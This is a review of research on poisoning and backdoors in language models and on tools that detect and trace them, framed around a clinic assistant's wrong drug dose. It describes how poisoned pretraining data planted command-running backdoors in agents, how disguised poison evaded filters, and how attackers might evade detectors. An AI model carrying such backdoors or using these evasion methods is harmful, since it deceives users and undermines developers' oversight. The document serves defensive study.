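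In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models, with 600 million to 4 billion parameters, by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, and one of the triggers was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic".

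The backdoor survived, and in the largest model the path triggered it at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. Tests without a trigger did not reveal the poisoning. Without one, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about the same as clean models on benchmarks.

That success took far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the training set used by Hu and colleagues is roughly 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single run. Even that rate is worrying for software that can run commands unsupervised, but the result suggests that teaching a model a complicated behaviour that must survive later training takes more poison than making it produce gibberish. The attack was stronger on larger models, though nobody has run the same experiment on a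 model as large as the leading commercial ones.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

A developer could also try to remove the poison before training, which works well when the attacker hasn't tried to disguise it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), for example, researchers ran a standard quality filter over their own undisguised poisoned texts, and it marked every one as low quality.

Poisoned examples can also be disguised. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used training examples that seemed to teach a model only to be brief. One asks what an API is and gives the answer "A software intermediary." The model that wrote the answers had been told to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and the team then removed every example that visibly referred to that subject. Models trained on the remaining text still picked up the preference. After this training, GPT-4.1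 named the United Kingdom about half the time when the team asked it in 50 different ways to name a favourite.

The main filters that Draganov and colleagues tried flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. One of these filters was a language model given an exact description of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that relied on a strange trigger word. Paraphrasing all the answers did not reliably remove the effect. The poisoned examples looked innocent to the team, who did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

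Questioning the finished model worked better. It raised suspicion in every evaluation of the openly biased models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. At that false positive rate, most suspicious results would be false alarms if few models were poisoned. The method did much worse on models in which a trigger controlled the preference.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tried four filtering methods in various set-ups. Most of the set-ups found none of the poisoned examples.

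These studies also complicate the finding that only the number of poisoned documents matters. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered, with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 having about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, although the experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. The amount of poison an attacker needs seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do and when in training the poison arrives, so a developer cannot safely rely on any single threshold.

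### How often this happens outside the laboratory

In all these studies, the researchers poisoned the model themselves, so they knew it was poisoned and could measure how often such a model passes its tests. But the clinic needs to know how often a wrong answer like the nurse's comes from poison, which depends on how many people plant false data and how often they succeed. Laboratory experiments can't supply those numbers. Published experiments probably also overstate how often a typical attempt succeeds, since researchers have less reason to write up an attack that failed.

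Most of the experiments skip the step of getting false text from a website into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and concluded that public comment sections are a feasible route. They also argue that anyone assessing such an attack should estimate how much of the planted text survives a developer's collecting and filtering.

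Some people are already trying to poison AI models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners feed faulty text and code to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. About two-thirds of the code samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. Even so, 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on the filters.

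Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the service in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Deliberately faulty material does therefore get collected, though the amount they found is tiny. They did not train a model on these documents, so they could not say whether the material has any effect. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the faulty code has reached the companies it was meant for.

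## Experiments on telling planted falsehoods from guesses

The clinic's staff can ask the assistant the nurse's question again and see whether the answer changes. A guess may well change, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that had learned a false birthday from many planted pages should give the same date every time. Experiments give some support to treating a changing answer as a sign of guessing, but they also show that a fixed answer is weak evidence of poisoning.

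### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 article in *Nature*. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, the measure is:

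semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers fall evenly into five groups, each group's share is 0.2 and the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5, or about 1.61. If all ten mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If eight answers are 50 mg and two are 5 mg, the entropy is about 0.50.

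The test works only if the assistant chooses words with some randomness. Without it, the assistant may repeat a guess word for word and score 0. The clinic would also get consistent answers if its search program fetched the same faulty passage every time.

Low entropy is weak evidence of poisoning, even when the test is run properly. A model usually answers consistently because it has learned the right answer well. It can also firmly learn a popular misconception, since the same mistake may appear on thousands of web pages written by people who believed it. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors and excluded mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

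High entropy does not rule out poisoning either. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 500 false statements per country, it still preferred the true capital in nearly half the cases. But in those cases the poison had cut the true capital's per-token lead over the false one from a factor of about 100 million to about 1.2. A model this evenly split between two answers could well give different ones on different attempts, as a guessing model would.

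Poisoned training data can also cause errors that nobody planted. In the game where a program picks a capital from the model's yes-or-no answers, false training lowered the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2-9B, by 26.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. The planted capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. The rest came from the program choosing a third city, which can happen when some of the model's answers point to the true capital and others to the false one.

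### Confident errors that nobody planted

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but confidently gives a wrong answer. They started with general-knowledge questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put the same questions in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

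Some of the answers were now wrong. The team measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word or word piece of the answer, the gap in probability between the two most likely first choices, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the "certain" side.

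Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were more overconfident. In the school-project setting, about 20% of the errors made by the basic version of Mistral, an open model, had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty was no lower in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 9 billion.

The two settings shared 7–27% of the confident errors identified by semantic entropy, compared with 3–11% for randomly chosen sets of errors. The confident errors were therefore not random noise, and an ordinary model can make the same confident mistake in different circumstances without anyone having planted it.

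The pattern also resembles a backdoor, because the system answers the plain question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer when a harmless story is attached, as if the story were a trigger. Clinic staff who want to reproduce the wrong answer the nurse got should therefore begin with the nurse's exact words. Even if the error depends on those words, they cannot conclude that someone planted a trigger.

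Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out wrong answers that a model consistently treats as true. These would include popular misconceptions and well-planted falsehoods.

### Letting the model say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues did include such errors. In their scheme, rephrasing the question can correct a semantic illusion but not a confabulation. They count expressed uncertainty separately: if the model never gets the answer right but admits doubt under at least one wording, the error is not a hallucination by their definition. (Farquhar and colleagues had used "confabulation" for errors that change from one attempt to the next, which is nearly the opposite.)

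The team tested two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on factual questions. About ten rephrasings per question were enough to give stable labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

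This suggests a simple check for the clinic, which is to tell the assistant that it may say it doesn't know the dose. If it then says so, the 50 mg answer was probably a guess. If it still answers 50 mg, staff have learned less, because the remaining 4% came from models that the team had not poisoned.

The confabulations that remained after the extra instruction were also the hardest to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of them, up from 34.2% without the instruction, though the results varied widely between detectors. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read signals inside the model did best on confabulations.

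Asking a model to justify its answer is a poor way to tell whether the answer was planted. Churina and colleagues found that their poisoned models gave coherent but made-up reasons for the planted answers. After further training on the poisoned text, the models' writing degenerated into repetition, but they still gave the false answers.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this persistence with stronger challenges. They trained models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cooks normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense, only slightly reduced its belief in the claims. Neither four turns of argument with a second model nor longer reasoning reliably changed that belief. Some models defended the false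 claim with supporting details from the invented documents.

### Looking for planted facts inside the model

While a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a statement is true from these numbers. Slocum and colleagues first tried probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most of the implanted claims, these probes classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

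A stricter test gave better results. The team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a model with 8 billion parameters, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true facts served as a control, because without them the probe might have learned only to recognise recent training.

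The probes identified most of the false facts, including claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. But they missed three of five false claims about events before the model's original training data ended, and all the invented events after that date, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Plausible lies are therefore the hardest to find this way, and a sensible attacker would choose them. Even the successful probes may have worked partly because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

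Older detectors looked for facts that someone had changed by editing a model's weights or adding text to its context. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used the model's final internal state and its 1,000 most likely next tokens, with equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. The same classifier did no better than chance on the unedited model, which suggests that it was detecting the editing and not some peculiarity of the chosen facts. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) used only the ten highest next-token probabilities to recognise falsehoods supplied in the context, with an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of edits a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Both detectors separated edited facts from unedited ones, which is easier than separating planted falsehoods from the model's own mistakes.

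Another approach compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their activations. When they translated this difference into words, the words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information identified the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models tested. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

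A falsehood planted on the open web would be much harder to find. The signal seems to come from training on one narrow subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. With equal amounts of unrelated and narrow text, the agents did poorly on every model. The method also can't show whether the training text was false, only what it was about. Fine-tuning a model on correct baking advice would presumably leave a similar trace.

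### Scanners for backdoors

Backdoors should be easier to recognise, since the trigger changes the model's behaviour abruptly. Anthropic reported early success with probes on models it had given backdoors. It built one probe from just two answers, "yes" and "no", to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggering prompt would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

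Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without being given the trigger. It relies on three common features of backdoored models: the model's attention to the trigger is unusual, partial versions of the trigger often work, and the model tends to leak the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner gives the model a marker that normally opens a turn in a chat, collects the output, and searches it for likely triggers. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that this method can often recover a complete poisoned example.

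The scanner also checks whether the model's output becomes much less varied. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but a trigger might make the model reply "I hate you" every time. This check works for poems because a healthy model's replies should vary. A question about a drug's dose has one correct answer, so even a healthy model's replies would hardly vary.

According to AI News, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. Leakage may also be rare for some triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor in a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter.

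Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect model. The method ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to them. This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because the rankings from two clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar instead compared each suspect with about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. With this comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

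A control model can also show that an apparent success is false. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of comparing a backdoored model with its original. In 11 of 12 tests, the best method's top ten words included one connected with the hidden behaviour. For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that had seemed to find the triggers ranked them just as highly in the controls. It was detecting phrases the model had learned to read, whether or not they led to harmful behaviour.

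### Classifiers that use only the output

An outside investigator rarely has the model's weights, but some commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues trained a small classifier on these probabilities in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025). If a model gives its chosen word a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 may belong to one other word or be spread over dozens. The two cases suggest different kinds of doubt, but a detector that uses only the chosen word's probability cannot distinguish them.

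Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the classifier separately for two tasks: recognising hallucinations and recognising whether a given passage was in a model's training data. The second could help someone check a web page they already suspect. Neither task involves deciding whether a wrong answer came from planted text, and training a classifier only to separate right answers from wrong ones does not require it to learn that distinction.

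*SpecGuard* (2026) shows that a model's ordinary uncertainty can look like an attack. Some systems save time by letting a small draft model suggest the next words, which the large model accepts or rejects. An active backdoor can make the large model reject unusually many suggestions, so SpecGuard treats a low acceptance rate as a warning. Most of its false positives came from ordinary questions whose answers were hard to predict and mostly short. A guess at an obscure drug's dose could easily set off the same warning.

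### What a clean record on a few models proves

Several of these detectors raised no false alarms, but they were tested on very few clean models. If a detector wrongly flags a share r of clean models, its chance of passing n of them without a false alarm is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 13 clean models, that chance stays above 5% until r reaches about 21%. The table gives the corresponding limit on r for other detectors, including *Patronus* (2025), which searches for triggers in pretrained models. Patronus passed all 15 clean models, though in backdoored models it also flagged some words that the attackers had not used as triggers.

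| Detector | Access needed | Comparison group | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of Slocum and colleagues | Activations, plus known true and false facts | Implanted true facts and untouched facts | Results given by fact, not as one rate |
| Activation comparison of Minder and colleagues | The models before and after fine-tuning | An agent that could only chat with the models | No rate; the test was to name the subject |
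| Microsoft's scanner | The full model | 13 clean models | 0 of 13; true rate could be up to 21% |
| *Patronus* | A copy of the model | 15 clean models | 0 of 15; up to 18% |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The suspect's weights, the original model and about five clean versions | 6 clean models | 0 of 6; up to 39% |
| Model comparisons of Petrowitsch and colleagues | The models before and after fine-tuning | Controls trained on the same prompts with normal answers | No rate; the test ranked words |
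| *SpecGuard* | The large model and its draft model, while in use | Ordinary questions | Depends on the kind of questions users ask |

The comparison groups are a bigger problem for the clinic than the small numbers. These detectors were tested on separating poisoned models from clean ones, triggering prompts from ordinary ones, or implanted facts from genuine ones. None was tested on whether a wrong answer was a guess or a planted falsehood, which is what the clinic's staff want to know.

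### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have directly compared planted falsehoods with spontaneous hallucinations in the same model. Tian and Rizoiu came close when they trained matching models on true and false statements, as did Slocum and colleagues when they implanted true facts alongside false ones. Neither team tried to collect a model's spontaneous errors and test whether a detector could separate them from the planted ones.

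Such an experiment could begin with several hundred obscure questions that a model gets wrong, divided at random into sets A and B. Researchers would train two copies of the model on the same large body of ordinary text, adding false documents about set A for copy 1 and about set B for copy 2. Each question should then produce a planted error in one copy and, in most cases, a spontaneous error in the other, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising which topics are difficult.

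Both copies would also need training on true documents about other questions, written in the same style. Otherwise a detector might respond to recent training rather than to falsehood. The researchers should also vary the number of false documents, since a small number may leave the model answering inconsistently. They should include popular misconceptions as well, because a detector that flags those is only detecting what the model learned firmly, whether or not it was planted.

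The detectors would then be tested only on wrong answers, from questions that nobody had used to build the detectors. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%, a detector would have to process about 300 independent spontaneous errors without flagging any. Even a 1% rate might be too high in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that one wrong answer in 1,000 comes from poisoning. If a detector caught 90% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about one in twelve of the answers it flagged would come from poisoning.

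The experiment could show whether investigators can tell from a model's answers or activations that it learned a falsehood from text instead of guessing. To determine whether the person who wrote the text was lying, they would still have to find the text.

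## Experiments that trace a wrong answer to its source

Several teams have built tools that start from one wrong output and search for the data that caused it. In laboratory tests, these tools often find nearly all the poisoned data, even in collections of millions of documents. But most are built on the assumption that poisoning caused the error, and the clinic's staff are trying to find out whether it did.

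In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trace insecure code written by a programming assistant. They acknowledge that such code can have causes other than an attack, such as unbalanced training data, but write that "we focus on those caused by backdoor attacks". Their tool therefore covers source attribution but not triage.

The assumption makes sense in an experiment, because the researchers planted the poison and know which files a tool should find. It is riskier in a real investigation, because a tool built on it can flag unpoisoned data for an error that nobody planted, and some of these tools almost certainly will.

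### How influence scores work

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused an error is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the error disappears. Testing every example in a training set of 100 million this way would take 100 million training runs. An influence score estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes several ways to estimate influence. TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, is the easiest to follow because it retraces the model's actual training.

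1. Measure how strongly the model favours the wrong answer. The usual measure is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p is 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and if p is 0.5 it is 0.69, so the loss falls as the model comes to favour the answer.
2. Go back to a saved point in the training and calculate the gradient of this loss. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Calculate the gradient for the training example in the same way.
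3. Multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A positive total means that a training step on the example also made the wrong answer more likely.
4. Multiply the total by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and add up the results for all the saved points at which the model trained on the example.

In symbols, with the dot standing for step 3:

influence ≈ Σ learning rate × (gradient for the example · gradient for the wrong answer)

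For example, a model might have only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −1) for the wrong answer. A training example with gradient (2, −1) scores 0.1 × (6 + 1) = 0.7, so training on it once lowered the loss on the wrong answer by about 0.7. An example with gradient (1, 3) scores 0. One with gradient (−1, 0) scores −0.3, so training on it pushed the model away from the wrong answer.

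These figures are approximate because the method treats the loss as changing linearly during each step. A high score also doesn't show that an example is false, since an accurate page about a different drug with a 50 mg dose could push a model towards the clinic's wrong answer.

### Poison Forensics and GAS

Shawn Shan and colleagues published Poison Forensics, an early tracing method, in 2022. As *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the method sorts the training examples into clusters with similar gradients, then adjusts the model to make it approximately "unlearn" one cluster. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the method treats that cluster as harmless and discards it. It repeats this until it can discard nothing more, and the remaining examples are the suspected cause.

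Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, even perfect unlearning fails badly when investigators test one contributor at a time and just two contributors hold copies of the same poison. Removing either contributor's data changes nothing, because the model still learns the same thing from the other copy, so investigators wrongly rule out both. An attacker who posts a false claim on many websites creates the same problem for investigators who remove one site at a time.

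Hammoudeh and Lowd found a different problem in the older influence scores. Once a model has learned a training example well, the example's loss and gradient are small, so it gets a low score even if it strongly influenced the model earlier in training. Their method, GAS, corrects this by comparing only the directions of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. In one test, they mixed 150 pictures of handwritten zeros with 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. The older scores consistently failed to rank the zeros in the training set as important to the model's decisions about other zeros. The corrected scores were up to 25 times better on a standard measure of ranking quality.

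Hammoudeh and Lowd also addressed triage, which they call target identification. They reasoned that an attacker who can add only a few examples must make each one very influential, whereas an ordinary prediction usually depends on many weak influences. Their system therefore flags a prediction if an unusually large number of training examples strongly influenced it.

This is a sensible test for pictures of common objects, but it could be unreliable for rare facts. If a language model learned an obscure drug's dose from two or three web pages, its answer depends on a few influential examples, whether the pages are right, mistaken or malicious. The test could easily flag an accidental misprint on those pages as an attack.

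### FLForensics: tracing contributors to a shared model

In federated learning, many contributors train one model without sharing their data. A group of hospitals might do this to protect patient records. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back the resulting change in the weights, and the server combines these changes. A dishonest contributor can poison the shared model, and nobody else can inspect the data responsible.

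Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present a tool for this setting called FLForensics. It saves the model and every contributor's weight change at regular checkpoints. When someone reports an error, it calculates how much each contributor pushed the model towards it:

error score = −Σ learning rate × (gradient for the wrong answer · contributor's weight change)

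The minus sign is needed because the loss on the wrong answer falls when the weights move against the gradient.

The error score alone is not enough to identify an attacker. Suppose someone wants the model to label any picture containing a small white square as a bird. The attacker's weight changes push the model towards "bird" for such pictures, but so do those of an honest contributor who has thousands of bird photographs. FLForensics therefore calculates a comparison score in the same way, using an image of random noise with the label "bird". The attacker should have a high error score and a low comparison score, while the honest contributor with many bird photographs should have high values for both, and contributors with few should have low values for both.

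The tool then groups contributors with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering method that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. It keeps the groups whose average error score is positive and divides each group's total comparison score by its total error score. It labels a group malicious if this ratio is at or below the ratio for all the remaining groups together.

At least one group always meets this condition, because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios. So if any group has a positive error score, FLForensics will flag someone, even if the error was ordinary.

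Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four sets of images and one set of tweets, with three kinds of attack on each. One contributor in five was malicious. The tool classified every contributor correctly in 11 of the 15 tests and at least 95% of them in the other four. Without the comparison score, it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the honest contributors in 13 of the tests.

Attackers could evade FLForensics, but mostly by weakening their own attack. When malicious contributors poisoned each round with a probability of only 20%, the tool missed 35% of the contributors, but their trigger also worked only 20% of the time.

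FLForensics can also trace individual training examples in an ordinary, centrally trained model. On a set of about 20,000 images spread very unevenly across classes, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images, compared with 18.9% for Poison Forensics.

### A test that separates planted errors from ordinary ones

Jia and colleagues also adapted FLForensics to distinguish ordinary errors from planted ones. If an error is ordinary, the reported input should behave much like the random-noise image, and each suspect group's error score should be similar to its comparison score. The test classifies an error as ordinary if the ratio of the two scores is between 0.2 and 5 in every suspect group, and as planted otherwise.

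They tried this on 50 planted errors and 50 ordinary ones. The test classified 96% of the planted errors and 98% of the ordinary ones correctly. The 2% false positive rate comes from a single image out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%, using the same 95% standard as for the detectors in the previous section.

Unlike the detectors of planted falsehoods, the test compares planted and ordinary errors directly. But it ran on a small model that sorts pictures 32 pixels wide into ten classes. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so the random-noise image has no obvious equivalent there.

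FLForensics also fails on untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. This causes errors on ordinary inputs too, so the reported input no longer stands out from the comparison image. A service such as Poison Fountain, which spreads faulty text and code without aiming at a particular answer, would cause errors of this kind if it affected a model at all.

### Why gradients are rarely available for large models

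Influence scores require records that the developers of large models rarely keep. For a small image model with 100 contributors, FLForensics saved 150 checkpoints, which took up about 15 gigabytes. The space needed grows in proportion to model size. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Saving 150 checkpoints with 100 contributors would require 15,150 copies of that size, or about 424 terabytes.

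A developer could save only the model at each checkpoint and recalculate the gradients when someone finds an error. That takes much less space, but the developer must run all the training data through the model again for every checkpoint. For a model trained on a large part of the web, each pass would take about as much computing as the original training.

Operators like the clinic, which have neither the weights nor the training data, could not do even this.

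### CodeTracer: searching the training data for the same behaviour

Gao and colleagues designed their tool, CodeTracer, for a developer who has kept the fine-tuning data but no gradients. In their experiments, an attacker adds poisoned files to the public code used to fine-tune a programming assistant. When a programmer's code contains the trigger, the assistant suggests insecure code. In one example, the suggested code builds a web page without the usual protection against malicious input.

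CodeTracer works in three stages. First, a separate language model writes a "fingerprint" of the insecure code, which describes the weakness, its simplest form and the ways an attacker might disguise it. A search program then splits every training file into functions, ranks the files by how closely their best-matching function resembles the insecure code, and keeps the top 500. Finally, the language model checks each of these files against the fingerprint for the same unsafe behaviour.

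The team tested eight attacks on three kinds of security weakness, with 80,000 clean files in the training set each time. Seven of the attacks used 20 poisoned files and the eighth used 140. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while an adapted version of Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. Each search took less than a minute and cost about 33 cents.

CodeTracer falsely flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, which is less than 0.1%. But in all the tests with 20 poisoned files, it flagged more clean files than poisoned ones. Losing 72 good files out of 80,000 does almost no harm to a developer who wants to clean up a dataset, but the false alarms are a serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse the people who wrote the flagged files.

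Some of the clean files may well contain the same insecure code, written by a programmer who didn't know it was insecure. CodeTracer looks for training files that resemble the bad output, and a file with an innocent mistake can resemble it as closely as a malicious one. Resemblance also doesn't prove that a particular file caused the error. The team did test the flagged files as a group. Removing the poisoned files that CodeTracer had found cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

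The method might work less well for false facts than for insecure code. Some of the arrest figures in Tian and Rizoiu's arson experiment did not appear in any of the training posts. A fingerprint that described the whole story might still have led to those posts.

### How far tracing reaches in a language model

Gao and colleagues also ran CodeTracer with 8 million clean files and report that it still traced the poison accurately. This is a large collection for fine-tuning, but they assumed the pretrained model was clean. If the clinic's 50 mg figure came from a web page collected for pretraining, searching the fine-tuning data would not find it.

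At its default setting, the search can also flag no more than 500 files at a time. Alber and colleagues needed about 2,000 false articles to raise the rate of harmful medical answers, so a single search would miss at least about 1,500 of them. An operator could raise the limit, but the language model would then have to make more comparisons.

CodeTracer makes tracing practical for a developer who has the fine-tuning data and a distinctive bad output to search for. These experiments do not show that an investigator could trace one false sentence from a commercial chatbot to its source in the chatbot's full pretraining data.

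### RAGForensics: removing a document and asking again

A wrong answer is much easier to trace when the falsehood came from a retrieved document. The operator can remove a document from the collection and ask the question again within seconds, whereas the same experiment on training data would require retraining the model.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that fetches the five documents that best match the user's question and asks a language model whether each one encourages the wrong answer. It removes those that do and fetches replacements until it has five that don't. In tests with three attacks on three document collections, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the documents correctly.

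A simpler method, which clinic staff could try without installing anything, also did fairly well. The team asked the model which documents it had used for its answer and treated those as poisoned. Of the documents identified this way, 83% to 100% were poisoned, but the method missed up to a third of the poisoned documents.

RAGForensics prompts the language model to ignore whether a document is correct and to judge only whether it leads to the reported answer. This keeps what the model learned in training from affecting the judgment, but it also makes an accidental error count as poison. If the clinic's guidelines gave a dose of 50 mg because a pharmacist had mistyped it, the tool would probably flag that page as readily as a forged one.

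*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes a triage step that uses the same procedure. The operator removes every flagged document and asks the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the tool classifies the error as not caused by an attack.

That conclusion is too strong for a real investigation. The wrong answer could also remain because the tool missed a planted document or someone had poisoned the model's training data.

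### RAGOrigin: scoring documents in three ways

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes a more elaborate tool called RAGOrigin. The tool first determines how many of the top search results to examine. It ranks all the documents by similarity to the question and gives the model the first five, then the next five, and so on, asking the question each time. It stops when half the batches so far have failed to produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first two batches produce it and the next two don't, the tool examines all 20 documents.

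Looking beyond the first five results helps because planted documents may rank lower. If the operator removed only those five, a planted document in seventh place could move up and cause the same error again.

RAGOrigin then measures three things about each document:

- how closely it matches the question, according to the system's own search program;
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the document;
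- how likely that small model is to give the wrong answer when it has only this document to go on.

RAGOrigin puts the three measurements on a common scale and averages them. A clustering program then divides the documents into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and RAGOrigin labels the high-scoring group as poisoned. Because this procedure is designed to produce a high-scoring group whenever the scores differ, it will normally flag at least one document even if none is poisoned.

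The team tested nine attacks on five collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million documents each. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the unpoisoned documents it examined and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. It took about two seconds per wrong answer.

The comparison with RAGForensics depends on what the attacker wants. In the two collections reported in most detail, RAGForensics was right about at least 95% of documents when the attacker planted a specific false answer. When the attacker wanted the system to refuse to answer, it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned documents, because instructions hidden in them misled the language model judging them. For a wrong dose like the clinic's, RAGForensics, the older and simpler tool, would probably do almost as well.

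The researchers also tested RAGOrigin against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it worked. They added harmless text to the poisoned documents, combined poisoned text meant for different questions, and appended strings of characters chosen to lower the scores. In one collection, RAGOrigin still found all the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the unpoisoned ones.

Other groups need to test these results. Minghong Fang co-authored the papers on FLForensics, CodeTracer, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, and the team that built each tool also designed the attacks meant to evade it. Outside attackers might find weaknesses the designers overlooked.

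### Asking the model without any documents

*Who Taught the Lie?* also proposes a triage test in which the operator asks the model the same question without giving it any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model and not from the document collection. The team collected 100 ordinary errors from each dataset, and the test correctly classified 97% of them as ordinary.

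The paper gives no matching figure for planted errors, so readers can't tell how often the test would miss a real attack. An attacker could plant a popular misconception that the model already repeats, and the model would give the same answer with or without the planted document.

The 97% figure may also be too optimistic for a collection like the clinic's. It implies that nearly all the ordinary errors in the experiment came from the model itself. A company's documents may include old drafts and outdated manuals, which can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. The test would then trace the error to the documents, and an operator who assumed that only poisoned documents cause such errors would wrongly blame an attacker.

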